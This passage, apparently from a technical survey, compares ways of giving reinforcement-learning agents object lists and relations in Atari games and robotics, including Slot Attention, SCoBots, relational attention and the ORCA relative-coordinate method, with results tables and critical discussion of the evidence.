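Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced, needs neither a grid nor boxes. A convolutional network turns the image into feature vectors $x_i$, one for each location. A fixed number of slots $s_j$, which are also vectors, start as random draws from a single distribution and change over three rounds until each describes, ideally, one object. Every round begins by scoring how well each location matches each slot:

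$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here k and q are learned linear maps, and D is the length of the vectors they produce. The denominator sums over the slots, so the attention weights at each location add up to 1 and the slots compete for attention. If there are two slots and they score 2 and 0 at a location, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the second slot's score rises to 2, each weight becomes 0.5. If the weights were normalised over locations instead, every slot could attend to the same paddle and none to the ball.

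Each slot then takes a weighted average of the locations it has won and updates itself:

$$u_j = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_l a_{lj}}\, v(x_i), \qquad s_j \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

The map v is also learned, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that determines how much of the old slot to keep. A slot that has been assigned most of the ball's pixels comes to represent the ball more closely, so it is assigned more of them in the next round. To train the whole system without labels, a decoder produces an image and a mask from every slot, combines them, and compares the result with the original image.

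Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. They scored how well the slots' grouping of pixels matched the true grouping, with random grouping scoring about 0 and perfect agreement 100. Slot Attention scored 98.8. On the eight Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues measured an average score of 4 for Slot Attention, which rose to 95 with the motion and continuity losses. They suggest that SPACE does better on plain Atari images because of its grid and its built-in assumptions about object size.

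For an agent that needs readable concepts, slots have two drawbacks. A slot does not contain its object's position as a separate number, so a program has to compute it from the mask. And because all slots start from the same distribution, any of them can end up representing the ball, and which one does can change from one frame to the next. According to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later versions such as SAVi process video and keep slots consistent over time, while DINOSAUR reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the image.

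### Pretrained models

Large vision models can now outline objects unlike anything in their training images. A detector such as Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a text prompt like "white ball", and a segmentation model such as SAM can turn a box into an exact outline.

In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) marked the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12, instead of describing them in words. A description may not cover every state an object can be in. Cutie, a pretrained video segmentation model, then tracked the objects by comparing each new frame with the marked ones.

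An agent called STORM, which learns to predict the game and trains on its own predictions, received the resulting object vectors along with the ordinary image. With 100,000 frames of training on each of 26 Atari games, the average human-normalised score rose from 114 to 135 per cent. It rose from 148 to 186 per cent on the 13 games where the vision models reliably found every relevant object, but only from 81 to 83 per cent on the other 13. We would expect this pattern if detection limits the benefit, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The vision models are weak at handling identical objects because they mostly learned to follow one object at a time. Cutie also describes each object with 2,048 numbers that people can't interpret, so a human-readable concept would need coordinates calculated from the objects' outlines.

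A general-purpose vision-language model can also produce the object list. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) prompted three such models to list the objects in a frame with their coordinates, and then to choose an action from the frame and the list. The table gives the models' detection accuracy over three games, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their scores in Space Invaders.

| Model | Detection F1 | Frame only | Frame and own list | Frame and true list |
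|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.715 | 80 | 150 | 175 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.189 | 95 | 80 | 170 |
| GPT-4o | 0.124 | 130 | 65 | 185 |

All three models benefited from an accurate object list, but an inaccurate list was worse than none. In Pong and Breakout, which have fewer objects, even Gemini's own lists helped. Each score averages only two runs, and all three models are now old, so the accuracies are weak evidence of what current models can do, though the finding that inaccurate lists do harm is more likely to hold.

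The methods also differ in what a person has to provide beforehand:

| Method | What a person provides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reading | Relevant bytes and decoding rules for each game | Named objects, followed over time |
| SPACE | Grid size, typical object size, number of background segments | Boxes and unnamed appearance vectors |
| SPACE with motion and continuity | The same, plus frame sequences and a motion detector | More accurate boxes, more distinct vectors |
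| Slot Attention | Number of slots | Unnamed slots with masks |
| Pretrained segmentation | Marked frames or a phrase for each object | Outlines with names |

### Naming the ball and measuring its speed

An agent needs to know which object each bounding box contains and how fast that object is moving, and speed can't be determined from a single frame. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, had to add both kinds of information when they built the first SCoBots agent with a learned object extractor, SPACE with the motion and continuity losses.

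To name the objects, the extractor groups their appearance vectors with k-means clustering, which divides points into a given number of groups around central points. The number of groups is set to the number of object types in the game. The extractor names each group, such as the ball, by comparing its centre with a small set of objects labelled by *OCAtari*. Each new object then gets the name of the nearest centre. Apart from the number of types and their names, the extractor learns without labels.

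Speed is the change in an object's position between frames, so a program must match objects across frames before it can calculate speed. Memory reading makes this easy because the same bytes always belong to the same object. Grandien and colleagues used a simple tracker that matches each object to the closest one in the previous frame. It starts new tracks for unmatched objects and deletes unmatched tracks.

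Suppose two identical sharks are at horizontal positions 50 and 56 and swim towards each other at 4 pixels per frame. In the next frame they are at 54 and 52. The tracker matches each shark to the closest new position, 50 with 52 and 56 with 54, so it calculates a speed of 2 pixels per frame for both instead of 4. It has also swapped the sharks, so both appear to turn around in the following frame. Grandien and colleagues note that objects crossing paths may spoil a single frame, while objects that overlap for several frames can cause serious trouble.

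Missed objects cause a different problem. The program that calculates the relations must give every concept a number, and it uses zero when one of the objects is absent. But a vertical distance of zero between the ball and the agent's paddle also means that the two are level, in which case the agent should stay where it is. A single missed detection also ends the ball's track, so when the ball reappears there is no previous position from which to calculate its speed. A Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its earlier movement and corrects the prediction with each new detection, could fill such gaps. Grandien and colleagues suggest adding one but did not use one.

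### Adding noise to perfect positions

The easiest way to test how much accuracy matters is to corrupt correct object positions. To test SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed each object with a probability of 5 per cent and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to both coordinates. The agents, which used neural networks to choose their actions, trained with this noise. Performance dropped noticeably in only one of the nine games, Kangaroo.

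This is encouraging, but such noise does little harm in a game like Pong. The error in the vertical distance between two objects is about 3 × √2 = 4.2 pixels, while a paddle 16 pixels high can be off by 8 and still hit the ball. The errors are also independent from frame to frame, so an agent that keeps following the ball soon corrects them. An object is missing from both frames in only one of every 400 consecutive pairs.

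A policy that looks further ahead would have more trouble. To predict the ball's height ten steps from now, it has to add ten times the ball's vertical velocity to its current height, which gives $11y_t - 10y_{t-1}$. If the two measured heights have independent 3-pixel errors, the prediction is off by about 45 pixels, nearly three times the height of the paddle. How much 3 pixels of noise matters therefore depends on which concepts the policy uses.

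The noise is also milder than the errors of a real extractor. Delfosse and colleagues based its level on the detection results of SPACE with motion and continuity, but that method's average F-score of 85 per cent would mean 15 per cent of objects missed if misses and false detections were equally common. Real errors are also seldom independent. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of noise in robot control, lists viewpoint, partial concealment and the object's pose among the factors that affect them. An extractor that loses the ball whenever the ball touches a paddle fails at the same critical moment every time, and averaging over frames will not correct this.

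In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use readable rules to choose among skills such as rescuing divers, while neural networks carry out the skills. They raised the rate of missed objects to 10 per cent, kept the 3-pixel noise, and used each missed object's last known position. When the noise appeared only at test time, every agent lost a significant part of its score in Seaquest, although those with rules still rescued relatively many divers. When the noise was also present in training, their agents lost little. Adapting to imperfect detection during training seems to matter at least as much as the size of the errors.

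In Kangaroo, all the agents improved when noise appeared only at test time, whereas SCoBots got worse in the same game. Emunds and colleagues suspect that noise in training encourages exploration and discourages reliance on spurious cues, but that cannot explain an improvement in agents that trained without noise. Perhaps the noise freed agents that would otherwise have got stuck, but nobody has tested this.

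### Pong and Boxing with learned objects

The study by Grandien and colleagues is more informative because its errors come from a real extractor. They trained the extractor on 2,048 short sequences of frames from random play in Pong, Boxing and Skiing, repeated this five times for each game, and used the most accurate version to train the agents.

Extraction worked best in Boxing, where there are only two large boxers to find. It was slightly worse in Pong because the extractor often missed the ball. It was worst in Skiing, where the extractor correctly found and named about four out of five objects and labelled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues left Skiing out of the playing tests because its main reward comes so late that even ordinary deep agents fail to learn the game.

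For Pong and Boxing, they trained networks with one or two hidden layers on either the full set of relational concepts or a smaller set that people had judged relevant. They then turned each network into a set of if-then rules. The table gives the average scores. For comparison, a pixel agent scores 16.4 out of a possible 21 in Pong and 90.3 out of a possible 100 in Boxing.

| Game, concepts, layers | Network, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, learned objects |
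|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, full, two | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, full, one | 17.0 | 5.4 | −15.8 | −3.2 |
| Pong, smaller, two | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Pong, smaller, one | 14.6 | −1.0 | 10.6 | −3.8 |
| Boxing, full, two | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, full, one | 97.0 | 56.8 | 77.4 | 9.2 |
| Boxing, smaller, two | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Boxing, smaller, one | 47.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 38.2 |

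In Pong, two-layer networks with learned objects play about as well as the pixel agent, and the best set of rules comes close. So an agent can turn pixels into readable rules and still play well. In Boxing, no agent with learned objects plays nearly as well as the pixel agent, even though the extractor is more accurate than Pong's. A possible reason is that a detection score weights every object and frame equally, whereas landing a punch may depend on a few pixels at one moment.

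The Boxing scores also show that errors can accumulate. With the full set of concepts and two layers, using learned objects instead of true ones lowers the network's score from 93.0 to 65.0, and turning the network into rules lowers it by another 13.2 points, to 51.8. With true objects, the same conversion lowers the score by only 1.8 points. One explanation is that a misplaced boxer distorts every concept that involves him, and such errors more easily lead to a wrong action in rules with sharp thresholds than in a network that weighs many inputs. With the smaller set of concepts, however, the conversion lowers the score less with learned objects than with true ones, so the errors do not always compound.

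Even modest error rates compound along such a chain. If finding, naming and tracking an object each succeed 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all three succeed 86 per cent of the time. For a relation between two objects, that falls to 74 per cent. Training the components separately makes this worse because the extractor gets no signal about which of its errors lower the score, whereas a pixel agent's network is trained end to end on the reward.

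These results come from one training run per configuration and five test games, so small differences mean little. The drop from 93 to 65 is too large to dismiss, but the irregular pattern among the one-layer networks could be due to chance.

Difficulty detecting the ball in Pong may also encourage shortcuts. The opponent's paddle is a misleading cue, but it is bigger and easier to detect, so a learned extractor may track it more reliably than the ball. If the extractor often gives a false zero for the distance to the ball, the agent may learn to rely on the paddle instead. Grandien and colleagues did not test their agents with the opponent hidden or stopped, so the agents' good Pong scores do not show that they followed the ball.

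### How much accuracy is enough?

Robotics researchers have measured the effect of detection errors more directly, and found that it depends on the task and on how the policy uses the detections. In *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), a robot policy's average performance score fell from 89.4 to 25.7 per cent when the researchers deleted 60 per cent of the boxes around its target. A version that could also refer back to the first frame still scored 80.8 per cent. In *FOCI Policy* (2026), performance declined gradually on most tasks as errors in the objects' poses grew, but fell by more than half on tasks that need precise alignment.

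Errors in position are probably the most damaging kind for relational concepts. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how errors in objects' centres, sizes and rotations affected a robot opening a cabinet. Errors in the centres did the most harm, because the program uses the centres to work out relations such as "behind" and "on". Even so, success fell only from 68 per cent with low noise to 61 per cent with high noise.

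Most of the main results for object-based Atari agents still assume almost perfect extraction. Delfosse and colleagues describe the objects used for their SCoBots scores as "quasi-perfect". The agents in *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), which learn the meaning of relations such as "left of", still take their objects from *OCAtari*, and Emunds and colleagues supply objects directly from the game. This is a sensible way to study the later stages in isolation. But when such an agent matches a pixel agent's score, it has solved an easier problem, because it did not have to extract the objects from pixels.

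Whether the object list comes from memory or from a visual extractor matters most for robustness. Recolouring a boxer ruins a pixel agent's play but hardly affects an agent that gets a list of objects. If that list comes from memory, it doesn't depend on the boxer's colour, so the agent would pass this test even if a visual extractor would have failed. A learned extractor trained only on a white boxer could miss a red one or mislabel it. Researchers would have to test the learned extractor on the recoloured game before crediting the object-centric state with this robustness, but Grandien and colleagues tested theirs only on the original games.

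## How are relations between objects given to the agent?

An object list gives each object's place on the screen, but the right action usually depends on where objects are relative to each other. If the ball is at height 96, the agent should move the paddle one way when the paddle is at 60 and the opposite way when the paddle is at 120. There are three main ways to supply this comparison. A programmer can write functions that compute named relations, a network can learn relations during training, or the object list can give every position relative to one chosen object, the anchor.

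### Named functions

SCoBots (short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) use named functions. Delfosse and colleagues divide the policy into three steps:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu_{\mathcal F}\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is a short sequence of recent frames. The object extractor ω turns it into an object list $\Omega_t$. The relation extractor μ applies a set of functions $\mathcal F$ to these objects and collects the results in a vector $\Gamma_t$. The action selector ρ chooses the action $a_t$ from this vector alone. A person can therefore read the agent's information both as objects and as relations. Training changes only ρ, because programmers write the functions beforehand and the objects come from the game's memory.

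The table lists the functions and their values for the invented Pong frame from the first section. In that frame, the agent's paddle is at (140, 120) and the ball is at (100, 96), moving 4 pixels right and 2 down per step.

| Function | Applies to | Result | Value in the Pong frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed distance | two objects | differences in x and in y | −40 and −24 |
| Euclidean distance | two objects | length of the straight line between them | 46.6 |
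| Centre | two objects | midpoint of that line | (120, 108) |
| Trajectory | two objects | point on one object's path that is closest to the other | (141.6, 116.8) |
| Speed | one object | pixels per step | 4.5 |
| Velocity | one object | movement in x and in y | 4 and 2 |
| Colour | one object | a basic colour name | white |

Another function keeps only the k objects closest to the player. The set can also include the identity function, which passes on an object's own properties unchanged, so the action selector can still use a raw value such as an object's height.

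A quantity with a readable name may not be the one a player needs. In this frame the trajectory function gives a height of 116.8, very close to the 116 at which the ball will reach the paddle. If the ball moved 2 pixels right and 4 down instead, it would arrive at height 176, but the function would give 131, the height of the point on the ball's path closest to the paddle. An agent that moved its paddle to 131 would miss by a wide margin.

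Delfosse and colleagues also chose by hand which functions to keep for each game. For Pong they kept directed distance and velocity. They kept the trajectory function only for Tennis and the centre function only for Skiing, and they dropped Euclidean distance and colour names for every game. Euclidean distance is easy to omit because it discards direction, which usually determines the action.

### From 3 objects to 20

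A set of n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 3 objects in Pong make 3 pairs and 20 objects make 190. Directed distance alone uses two numbers per pair, which gives 6 numbers for Pong and 380 for 20 objects. A function of three objects would apply to one combination in Pong but to 1,140 in a scene with 20 objects.

This growth lengthens training. In Pong, the agent with the full set of functions trained in 7 hours and 41 minutes, compared with 10 hours and 55 minutes for the pixel agent. In Kangaroo, which has many more objects, it needed 21 hours and 21 minutes, about twice as long as the pixel agent. After people removed the functions and objects they considered unimportant, the Kangaroo agent trained in 6 hours. Training is slow partly because the program computes the relations one after another on an ordinary processor, and Delfosse and colleagues expect a graphics processor to help.

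Even if relations could be computed faster, adding more of them would give the learning algorithm more quantities that may happen to correlate with success, and give a person more to check. Keeping only the closest objects limits the number of relations. Delfosse and colleagues kept two objects in Kangaroo and Skiing and four in Freeway and Bowling. But this assumes that distant objects don't matter in the game, and someone has to judge whether that is true.

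### Playing without the relations

Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the relations contribute by removing the relation extractor, so that the action selector received only the objects' own properties. Performance dropped significantly in only one of nine games, Seaquest, when the action selector was a neural network, but it dropped in six when the selector was a decision tree distilled from such a network.

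A neural network can compute most of the relations from its inputs. For example, a single artificial neuron can multiply the ball's height by 1 and the paddle's by −1 and add the results, which gives the vertical distance. An ordinary decision tree can't do this because it only compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can't subtract one input from another.

Suppose the rule is to move whenever the ball is more than 8 pixels above or below the paddle. A tree needs only two tests for this if it is given the distance. If it is given the two heights instead, it must first test roughly where the paddle is, then compare the ball's height with thresholds for that position. Dividing the paddle's range in Pong, about 156 pixels, into 20 bands of 8 pixels takes 19 tests to separate the bands and two more in each band, 59 in all, and the thresholds can still be off by 4 pixels. A person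 would also have trouble recognising those 59 tests as "follow the ball".

For an agent with a neural action selector, then, named relations mainly help people who want to read or edit the agent. The ablation only measured scores on the original games, so it did not test whether relations make an agent more robust. The Seaquest results are also puzzling. Seaquest is the only game in which the network did worse without relations, yet it is also the only one for which people's hand-picked selection contained no relational functions, and the agent with that selection scored more than twice as much as the agent with the full set.

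### Relations learned by attention

Hand-written functions require someone to know in advance which relations matter. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the network find them. Their agent has no object extractor. A convolutional network divides the image into a grid of cells, and each cell's features, together with its coordinates, count as one entity. The entities then exchange information by self-attention:

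$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Learned linear maps give every entity a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the number of entries in a key. The dot product of one entity's query and another's key measures how relevant the second entity is to the first. The softmax turns an entity's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the entity receives the weighted average of all the values. If a red key in the game scores 3 with a red lock and 0 with two other objects, the lock's weight is 0.91 and the others get about 0.05 each. The same maps apply to every pair, however far apart, so a relation learned in one part of the image can be used everywhere. Several sets of maps, called heads, run in parallel and can pick up different relations.

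They tested this on Box-World, a 12-by-12 room of coloured keys and locked boxes. Each key opens locks of its own colour, most boxes contain another key, and one box contains a gem. A key works only once and some boxes lead to dead ends, so the agent has to plan which to open. The agent with attention solved over 98 per cent of levels, while one with extra convolutional layers in place of attention solved fewer than 75 per cent. Both had trained on levels where the gem was at most four boxes away. When it was six, eight or ten boxes away, the attention agent solved more than 88 per cent, while the other solved 5 per cent at six and none at eight or ten. On levels that required key and lock pairings that had previously appeared only on wrong paths, the attention agent solved 97 per cent and the other 13 per cent.

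The attention agent's advantage was much smaller in seven short scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II than in Box-World, which is designed to demand relational reasoning. The attention agent beat a human grandmaster in four of the scenarios, while the version without attention beat the same player in two and tied in a third. Zambaldi and colleagues describe the attention agent as at least as good as the other version in every scenario, but it scored lower in the one about collecting minerals and gas (4,906 against 5,055). When agents that had learned to control two soldiers had to control five without further training, the best attention agent did better than its counterpart, but results varied greatly from run to run and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

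Attention also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every entity with every other. The StarCraft agent's 8-by-8 grid has 64 entities, so each head computes 4,096 weights every time it is applied. Training took 10 billion steps, and the researchers ran about 100 experiments per scenario. In graph neural networks, which pass messages along connections between objects, computation also grows with the square of the number of objects if every object connects to every other. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several alternatives, including linear relation networks, which need less computation.

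Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, developed that alternative for a simulated robot with three fingers, which had to push or lift one particular cube to a goal. Their network computes only the relation of each object $o_i$ to the goal $o_g$, and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Bigl(f\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i g(o_i, o_g)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

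The functions f and g are learned, and the normalisation keeps z on the same scale when the number of objects changes. With nine cubes and three fingers, there are 12 relations to compute. Relating everything to everything, including the goal, would require 13 × 13 = 169 relations.

All the agents trained with three cubes. An attention agent modelled on that of Zambaldi and colleagues got worse with every cube added or removed, and failed completely with more than two extra cubes. The linear relation network kept its performance with up to nine irrelevant cubes. A version that computed all 169 relations did too, so the shorter list saved computation but was not needed for the skill to transfer. When Mambelli and colleagues replaced the relations with functions of single objects, the agent could not learn the task at all. This loss is much greater than in the SCoBots ablation, probably because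 this network processes each object separately before adding the results, so it cannot identify early on which cube matches the goal.

Another way to restrain attention is to let the network learn which relations to ignore. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second learned score to every pair of entities, which sets the probability of keeping the connection between them. A penalty pushes the share of open paths through the network towards 5 per cent. At least in the first layer, the decision to keep a connection depends only on the two entities concerned. Other methods use the whole image to decide what to hide, and that decision can go wrong when the image is new.

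This group at Delft used Procgen, a collection of games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 new ones. The table shows average scores on the training levels and on the new levels for five of the ten games.

| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.9 → 2.2 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 13.2 → 11.0 |
| Chaser | 7.8 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 2.7 | 9.3 → 8.7 |
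| Leaper | 4.1 → 3.7 | 9.7 → 8.9 | 9.8 → 9.1 |
| Maze | 9.3 → 4.7 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 9.8 → 5.4 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 → 8.9 | 9.7 → 8.4 | 9.5 → 8.8 |

On new levels, ordinary attention beat the convolutional network in seven of the ten games and lost in three. Masked attention beat ordinary attention in all ten, though narrowly in some. Horsch and colleagues attribute this advantage to better generalisation, but much of the improvement already appears on the training levels. In Maze, for example, masking raised the training score by 4 points and the score on new levels by only 0.5. Learning to ignore most relations evidently helps an agent learn the training levels as well as generalise to new ones.

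### Reading a learned relation

People can inspect attention weights. In Box-World, Zambaldi and colleagues found a head in which each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. Matching keys and locks have the same colour, so this could have been mere colour matching, but they found the same link when they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours. Horsch and colleagues observed that their masked agent in Dodgeball attended mainly to its immediate surroundings, while an agent with ordinary attention also attended to distant enemies and parts of the walls.

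There is some evidence that such maps correctly locate the information an agent uses. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) reports that scores on four Atari games did not fall when all attention weights below a tenth of the largest one were set to zero. The agent was therefore not relying on regions that look unimportant on the map.

But locating information only partly explains a decision. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use importance maps of Atari agents and found that the explanations drawn from them were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and testing these by changing the game. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), a study of language models, makes the related argument that if very different attention weights would lead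 to the same output, the original weights can hardly be the reason for it.

With an attention network, people lose the ability to edit the relations an agent uses. In a SCoBots agent, the vertical distance between the two paddles has a name and a fixed place in the list, so a person can delete it. An attention network may spread this distance across several heads and layers and mix it with other information. A strong attention weight between the paddles would be as ambiguous as the importance maps of Pong.

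### Positions relative to an anchor

A designer can also let the network learn which relations to use, but make the most useful ones easy to find. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), a study of simulated pedestrians, distinguishes three ways to describe a scene. Absolute observations use fixed coordinates, relative ones put the agent at the origin, and egocentric ones also rotate the scene to match the agent's heading. Absolute observations give a better overview, which may help coordination, while the other two make it easier to reuse experience in a new place.

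An agent-centred view had already helped in earlier experiments with images. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) compares a fixed view of a grid world with a smaller view centred on the agent. The centred view made the training task harder to learn but significantly improved performance on the test tasks. In control experiments, seeing less of the world did not by itself improve test performance, so the paper attributes the improvement to the agent's constant position in the image.

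Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, shifted, turned and cropped the images of simple arcade games around the player's character, and found that agents then played new levels better. But one shortcut remained in a simplified version of Zelda, where the key and the door were always on the left in training and always on the right in the test, and the agent had learned to go left. Turning the image to match the character's direction did not remove this shortcut, because the character's own picture turned as well and the agent could work out from its pixels which way was left. The researchers had to replace the character with a plain square to remove this cue.

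Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to object lists. Their method, ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor), leaves properties such as an object's type alone and converts its position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$ into

$$\Delta p^i = R\,(p^i - p^{\psi}), \qquad \Delta v^i = R\,(v^i - v^{\psi})$$

where ψ marks the anchor and R turns the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. Objects in Atari games mostly have no meaningful direction, so there R does nothing and ORCA amounts to subtraction.

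The main example is Asterix, in which the player collects objects such as cauldrons on a series of horizontal platforms. If the player is in row 1, column 0, and a cauldron is in row 1, column 5, subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5). A player in row 3, column 4, and a cauldron in row 3, column 9, give the same result. In absolute coordinates these are different inputs, and the agent may have to learn on each platform separately that it should go right, whereas with ORCA it needs to learn this only once.

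The proof that this always works is short. Move the whole scene by any vector b, and the relative position becomes

$$(p^i + b) - (p^{\psi} + b) = p^i - p^{\psi}$$

so b cancels out. If someone also rotates the scene by a matrix $R_g$, the anchor's direction rotates with it and R becomes $R R_g^{\top}$. The relative position is then $R R_g^{\top} R_g (p^i - p^{\psi})$, which equals the original because $R_g^{\top} R_g$ is the identity. Velocities work the same way. The policy receives exactly the same input before and after the change, so it must give every action the same probability.

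ORCA preserves the relations between objects other than the anchor. Subtracting one object's relative position from another's gives the displacement between them, because the anchor's position cancels. Twenty objects therefore need only 19 relative positions instead of 190 pairs. However, ORCA removes the anchor's absolute position, so an agent that needs to know how close it is to the edge of the screen has to infer this from fixed objects, if there are any in the list.

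### What the change of coordinates achieves

Derstroff and colleagues combine ORCA with a transformer, a network built from layers of attention, to make ORBiT (Object-Relative inductive-Bias Transformer). They compared it with the same transformer using absolute coordinates (OCT) and with simple fully connected networks using either absolute or relative coordinates. Each agent trained five times on each of 13 Atari games, for 40 million frames each time. The object-based agents took their objects from the game's memory.

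The table gives the average human-normalised score, where 1 is the level of the human reference, and the average loss in two tests without further training. The first test shifts the whole picture within its frame, and the second uses altered games from HackAtari. Each test covers ten games, and both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Agent | Coordinates | Score | Loss in shifted frame | Loss in altered games |
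|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ORBiT) | relative | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |
| Transformer (OCT) | absolute | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Simple network | relative | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Simple network | absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Pixel agent | none | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

The agents with ORCA were certain to pass the shifted-frame test, because the shift provably leaves their inputs unchanged. The test is more informative about the other agents, since it shows that an agent with a perfect object list can lose half its performance when the same number is added to every coordinate in the list.

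The doubling of the transformer's score is impressive, but it may partly reflect the transformer's difficulty with absolute positions. In Boxing, OCT scored −11, which is worse than random play, while the simple network with absolute coordinates scored 93, so an agent can learn the game from absolute positions. OCT probably did worse because a simple network receives all positions together and can subtract them directly, whereas a transformer must first learn to pass the player's position to every other object. ORCA removes the need for this step. Derstroff and colleagues also used standard training settings without tuning them for each agent, so OCT might do better with different ones.

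The overall score also hides large differences between games. ORBiT averaged 213,542 points in Asterix, compared with 10,848 for OCT and 2,800 for the pixel agent, and also scored well above the pixel agent in Breakout, Gopher and Tennis. But the pixel agent had the higher average in eight of the 13 games. Its lead was slight in some, such as Boxing, but wide in several, including Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar.

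These results are mostly consistent with the SCoBots ablation, in which removing relations barely changed the performance of neural agents. Relative coordinates raised the simple network's overall score from 0.62 to 0.77, but most of this improvement comes from games that Delfosse and colleagues did not test, such as Alien and Gopher. Of the six games in both studies, only Tennis shows a clear gain, from 8 to 22 points. In the other five (Asterix, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo and Pong), the simple network scored about the same with or without relative coordinates, given how much its results varied.

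The average loss in altered games is small, but ORBiT's score dropped sharply in at least one case. On the second level of Ms. Pac-Man, which has a different maze, it fell from 2,449 points to 214. The object list doesn't include the maze, so no choice of coordinates can provide the maze's layout.

The largest effect came in a simulation of table football, where each side controls four rods and the ball is the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues trained five agents of each kind by self-play and had each pair of methods play for 50,000 goals. ORBiT beat OCT by 49,927 goals to 73. A simple network that received joint positions instead of an object list scored 330 against ORBiT. That simple network also beat OCT heavily, so OCT is again a weak opponent, and the researchers did not compare ORBiT with hand-coded players or with people. Still, ORBiT and OCT differ only in their coordinates, so the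 coordinates clearly mattered for the network they share.

### Choosing the anchor

The proof holds for any anchor, so the choice of anchor would hardly matter if insensitivity to shifts were the main benefit. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in Tag, a small game in which the player chases a target around a square arena among five distractors and two fixed landmarks. Objects in Tag face a direction, so ORCA also rotates the scene. If the player is at (5, 5) facing up and the target is at (5, 8), the target's relative position is (3, 0), or 3 units straight ahead. If the player instead faces right and the target is at (8, 5), the relative position is the same.

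The table shows the typical number of catches in 500 steps for ORBiT and the simple network, trained separately with each anchor.

| Anchor | ORBiT | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Anchoring positions to the landmark makes the input as insensitive to shifts of the whole scene as anchoring them to the player does, yet the agents play no better than with absolute coordinates. The benefit in Tag must therefore come from having the relation between player and target directly available, which both the player and target anchors provide. With a distractor as the anchor, every position also changes whenever the distractor moves, which makes the agents play worse.

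Choosing an anchor is therefore much like choosing a named function, because someone has to know which object matters. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchor by hand for every game. With the right anchor, ORBiT also handled new numbers of distractors, catching the target about 22 times whether there were none or ten. By contrast, the attention agent that Mambelli and colleagues tested failed when the number of cubes changed. However, the distractors in Tag never get in the player's way, whereas a robot may have to work around extra cubes.

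### The opponent in relative coordinates

ORCA removes the dependence on absolute position but not the misleading cue from Pong. With the agent's paddle as the anchor, the input still contains the heights of the ball and the opponent relative to that paddle. Moving the whole scene changes neither height, so the proof does not show which one an agent will use.

The scores of the individual agents in Pong are nevertheless surprising:

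| Agent | Coordinates | Ordinary Pong | Shifted frame | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ORBiT) | relative | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Simple network | relative | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Transformer (OCT) | absolute | 18 | −15 | −20 |
| Simple network | absolute | 18 | −9 | −19 |
| Pixel agent | none | 17 | −19 | 17 |

ORBiT is the weakest of the five in ordinary Pong. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game is harder without absolute positions, but the simple network also lacked them and scored 18.

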